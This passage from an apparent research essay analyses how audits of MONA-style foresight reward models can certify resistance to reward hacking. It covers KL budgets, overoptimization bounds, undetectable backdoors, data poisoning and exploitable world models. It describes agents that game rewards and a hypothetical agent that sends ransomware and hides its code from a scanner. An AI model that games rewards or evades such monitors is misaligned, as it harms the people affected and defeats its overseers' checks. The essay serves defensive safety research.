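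How fast the exploit rate rises depends on the premium and the strength of the training. Many methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty multiplies each action's starting probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting policy takes the setup action 0.1% of the time, and the foresight model scores it 0.5 above every alternative. The trained policy then takes the setup action 13% of the time with $\beta=0.1$ and 96% of the time with $\beta=0.05$. Developers could make that change by editing one setting, and the foresight model would stay the same and the audit's results would remain valid.

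*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) studied preference reward models and found that accuracy alone may not predict how badly a policy will overoptimize them. Improvement on the reward model's own scores can also be misleading. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites results for best-of-$n$ search with an imperfect reward model. The model scores the selected answer above a single random answer in $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons, while the loss in true reward can grow roughly with $\sqrt{n}$. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the win rate from 91% to 99.9% and can increase the loss about tenfold.

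### The worst-case bound for a greedy agent

Developers could avoid relying on a test distribution if they could bound the model's error everywhere. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved what such a bound would guarantee. Suppose an estimate of the best achievable value is never wrong by more than $e$ in any state, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. A greedy agent then loses at most

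$$\frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with an optimal agent. At worst, the estimate is too low by $e$ for the best action and too high by $e$ for another, so the agent gives up $2e$, discounted by one step. It can repeat the mistake at every later step, and the discounts $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

With $e=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 9.9. Singh and Yee's version for estimates that score actions directly, as a foresight model does, is $2e/(1-\gamma)$, which gives 10. If each step could give a reward of up to 1, the best possible total would be 100, and a loss of 10 might be tolerable. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the loss can't exceed 1 anyway, so a limit of 10 guarantees nothing. Lowering the limit for action scores to 0.1 would require an error below 0.0005.

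An audit does not establish a uniform error, because $e$ is the largest error over all states and actions, and an audit samples only some of them. If 1,000 independent cases all have errors below 0.05, testers can infer that at most about 0.3% of the test distribution has larger errors, but not how large those errors are. Exploits are likely to be among those cases.

Singh and Yee acknowledge that nobody can compute $e$ in practice, since it requires the optimal values. They instead use $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ as an upper bound on $e$, where $\delta$ is the largest change that one step of lookahead makes to the estimates. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $100\delta$, and testers would still have to find the largest change over every state. The result also depends on the reward used for the lookahead. A model that had perfectly learned the optimal values of a hackable reward would have $\delta=0$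 under that reward, even though its estimates would include the full value of the exploit.

Another mismatch is that the theorem measures error against the best achievable value, while a foresight model normally predicts the value under its continuation policy.

### Proxies that nobody can hack

Some theorems limit what any audit can show. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a proxy and the true reward are unhackable, a policy change that increases the proxy reward cannot decrease the true reward.

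Their example is a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never reduces the number of clean rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms.

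This kind of safe simplification is no longer possible when the robot can also act at random. Skalse and colleagues consider any set of policies that contains an open region, which roughly means a region where every action probability can vary slightly in every direction. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not help, because it still contains an open region.

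For a foresight model, the proxy is the total of its scores and the true reward is the audited outcome. Unless the two rank policies identically, some change of policy raises the total score and makes the outcome worse, whatever the audit found. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and compares discounted totals, so it fits an agent trained on the sum of the scores better than a MONA agent. It also proves only that such a change exists. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward may well not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same criticism more bluntly and argues that a definition should include a threshold below which the true reward counts as too low.

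The theorem still has a practical use, because it does not apply to a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent hacking by limiting the possible policies or the optimization. If developers use a foresight model only to choose among 20 saved policies, for example, they can audit all 20 and compare the rankings directly.

### Flaws that nobody can detect

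*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can hide a flaw from every efficient test. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the classifier approves it.

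One construction adds a digital signature check to any existing classifier. Testers who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find one on which the altered classifier differs from the original. In a second construction, the company runs the agreed training method faithfully but chooses the random numbers dishonestly. This works even if the testers have the network's weights and training data. The first construction relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. The second also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it covers only particular simple kinds of network.

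These results matter if developers buy a foresight model, or the language model underneath it, from someone they do not trust. Further training may not remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build signature backdoors that survive it. Developers could demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure with honest randomness, though producing it would take considerable computation. Such proof does not solve the problem if the supplier also designs the procedure.

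Inherited exploit value normally arrives by a different route, through the outcome labels in honest training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this route cannot provide the same secrecy. If a training procedure can install a hidden rule from labelled examples alone, a defender with as many examples as the attacker can run the same procedure to recover the rule. An attacker therefore cannot use labels to install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

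Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The hidden rule applied to sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new sequences, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When it combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides did no better than chance, although the attacker's models had fitted much of their training data. A foresight model might similarly memorize high scores for recorded setup actions without giving high scores to new ones.

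The remaining obstacle is getting the examples. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input. Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and labelled each by whether it set off the backdoor. With one or two strings, this worked as well as knowing the rule. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy using 10,000 examples. An exploit that depends on many conditions could be just as hard to find in a foresight model.

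Kaneko's proof covers yes-or-no rules and examples from the same distribution on which the backdoor operates, so it applies to exploit value only by analogy. The analogy is encouraging because developers usually have the model's training data, but they lack labels showing which high outcomes came from exploits.

### Errors in a learned simulator

Some developers may use a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how the environment responds to actions, to generate training outcomes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a counterpart for such simulators of the theorem by Skalse and colleagues. On any set of policies with an open region, a simulator will rank some pair in the wrong order unless it ranks all policies as reality does or ranks them all equally. Restricting developers to finitely many policies helps less than it does in the original theorem, because a safe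 but imperfect simulator still may not exist.

The paper also gives a positive result for developers who can tolerate small errors. Let each step pay between 0 and 1, let $\delta$ be the largest error in the simulator's next-state probabilities (measured by total variation distance), and let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance. The simulator and reality then never disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions, provided that the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

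$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\delta=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the safe horizon is about 10.6 steps, or a discount factor of 0.905. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, and the paper's simpler rule then guarantees only that serious disagreements stay below about 10 points out of a possible 100.

The result assumes finitely many states and actions and concerns simulators, so it does not apply to a foresight model trained on real outcomes. For a model trained on simulated outcomes, it identifies a second source of false value, which would remain even if the reward had no exploits. It also supports using short horizons, but an agent that looks one step ahead still has the problem if its approval comes from long simulated runs.

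### What a certificate should specify

Since no audit can support an unconditional guarantee, developers should write down the conditions under which they rely on it.

| Item | What developers should record |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights, the training outcomes behind them, and the rule that turns scores into rewards |
| Exploit families | The families tested, the doses at which auditors found planted versions, and the detection and false-alarm rates |
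| Audited outcomes | The check that produced them and the share of planted hacks that it accepted |
| Continuation policies | The policies behind the training outcomes and those that completed the audited runs |
| Optimizer and budget | The algorithm, the number of candidates or training steps, and any limit on distance from the starting policy |
| Step size and horizon | What counts as one action, and how many later rewards can influence it |
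| History | How many earlier versions failed the audit, and what developers changed afterwards |
| Expiry | The events that require a new audit |

A certificate might cover one frozen model, twelve exploit families and a search over at most 16 candidates, and record that auditors had found 19 of 20 planted models with a premium of 0.05. Developers who later wanted to search over 1,000 candidates would need a new certificate. They would also need one to switch from search to reinforcement learning, because a process reward model can withstand an optimized text attack and still collapse when a policy trains against it.

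Even a small budget in KL divergence can allow a rare action to become common. If the starting policy takes a setup action 0.1% of the time, a policy that always takes it is only 6.9 nats away (the nat is the usual unit), and a limit of 1 nat still allows the rate to rise to about 22%. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a KL limit may offer no protection when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme errors are relatively common. A foresight model that predicts a probability between 0 and 1 avoids this case because its errors are bounded, but a model with unbounded scores may not.

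The choice of optimizer can limit overestimation. *Privacy Without Regret* analyses a search that picks a candidate at random, favouring those with high scores, instead of always taking the top one. As the number of candidates grows, the average overestimate of the chosen answer approaches a finite limit.

An audit of setup actions relies on the setup and the payoff being separate steps, so step size matters. If developers let the programming agent write its tests and its code in one step, the whole hack becomes a single action, which MONA does not protect against. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm within it.

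A certificate for strict MONA would also not cover an agent with a longer planning horizon, because hackable rewards could then reinforce a setup action without passing through the foresight model.

New weights, new tools for the agent, a changed grader and a newly discovered exploit are obvious reasons for a new audit. Drift in the policy is easier to miss. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that a reward model usually learns from an earlier policy's outputs but scores the current policy's outputs during training. Developers should therefore order a new audit if the policy starts taking actions that were rare in the audit, or if predictions rise faster than audited outcomes.

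Developers should also check fresh samples from the current policy on a schedule. If 300 independent trajectories contain no exploit, the policy's exploit rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Over 20 checks, some of these limits could easily be wrong. To have 95% confidence in all 20 together, developers would have to raise the limit at each check to 2%.

### Relying on a certificate or keeping outcomes out

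The first reason to rely on a conditional certificate is that a model can learn from realized outcomes to value steps that a human overseer would reject, such as Move 37. The impossibility theorems do not show that an exploit is likely within a small budget. A frozen model, a short search and regular checks on the current policy leave limited room for one, and developers can stop training when a check fails. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed MONA, advised in 2025 against using it for the systems of that time. They preferred better monitoring because they thought reward hacking could probably still be detected and fixed before it caused catastrophic harm.

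Farquhar and colleagues argue for keeping outcomes out by describing how detection can fail. They imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A basic scan of outgoing code would catch the first attempts. But if developers then trained the agent against the scanner, it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognized it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

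Repeated audits can select for undetected exploits in the same way. Suppose an audit catches 80% of contaminated models, and developers keep training new versions on the same hackable outcomes until one passes. If the results are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten contaminated models passes. That model would still have exploit value that the audit failed to detect. A certificate should therefore include the number of earlier failures, and developers should correct the outcomes rather than just retrain on them.

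Excluding outcomes also did little harm to performance in small experiments. In the programming environment, the MONA agent beat the ordinary agent on held-out tests even though its approval did not depend on whether its own tests were varied. In Loan Applications, the MONA agent reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. But both tasks had only two steps, and performance could suffer much more in long tasks where the value of an early step is hard to foresee. The prediction-market example also showed that excluding outcomes does not give complete protection.

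Farquhar and colleagues recommend considering MONA early in special cases where developers care greatly about a safety property, cannot tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures, and do not trust their monitor to catch them all. A conditional certificate is weakest in these same cases, because it limits the rate of detectable failures but never to zero. Where failures are easy to reverse and an independent check can score the outcomes, a certificate with a small budget seems a reasonable basis for using a foresight model. Developers can also train the model on audited outcomes from the start in those conditions.
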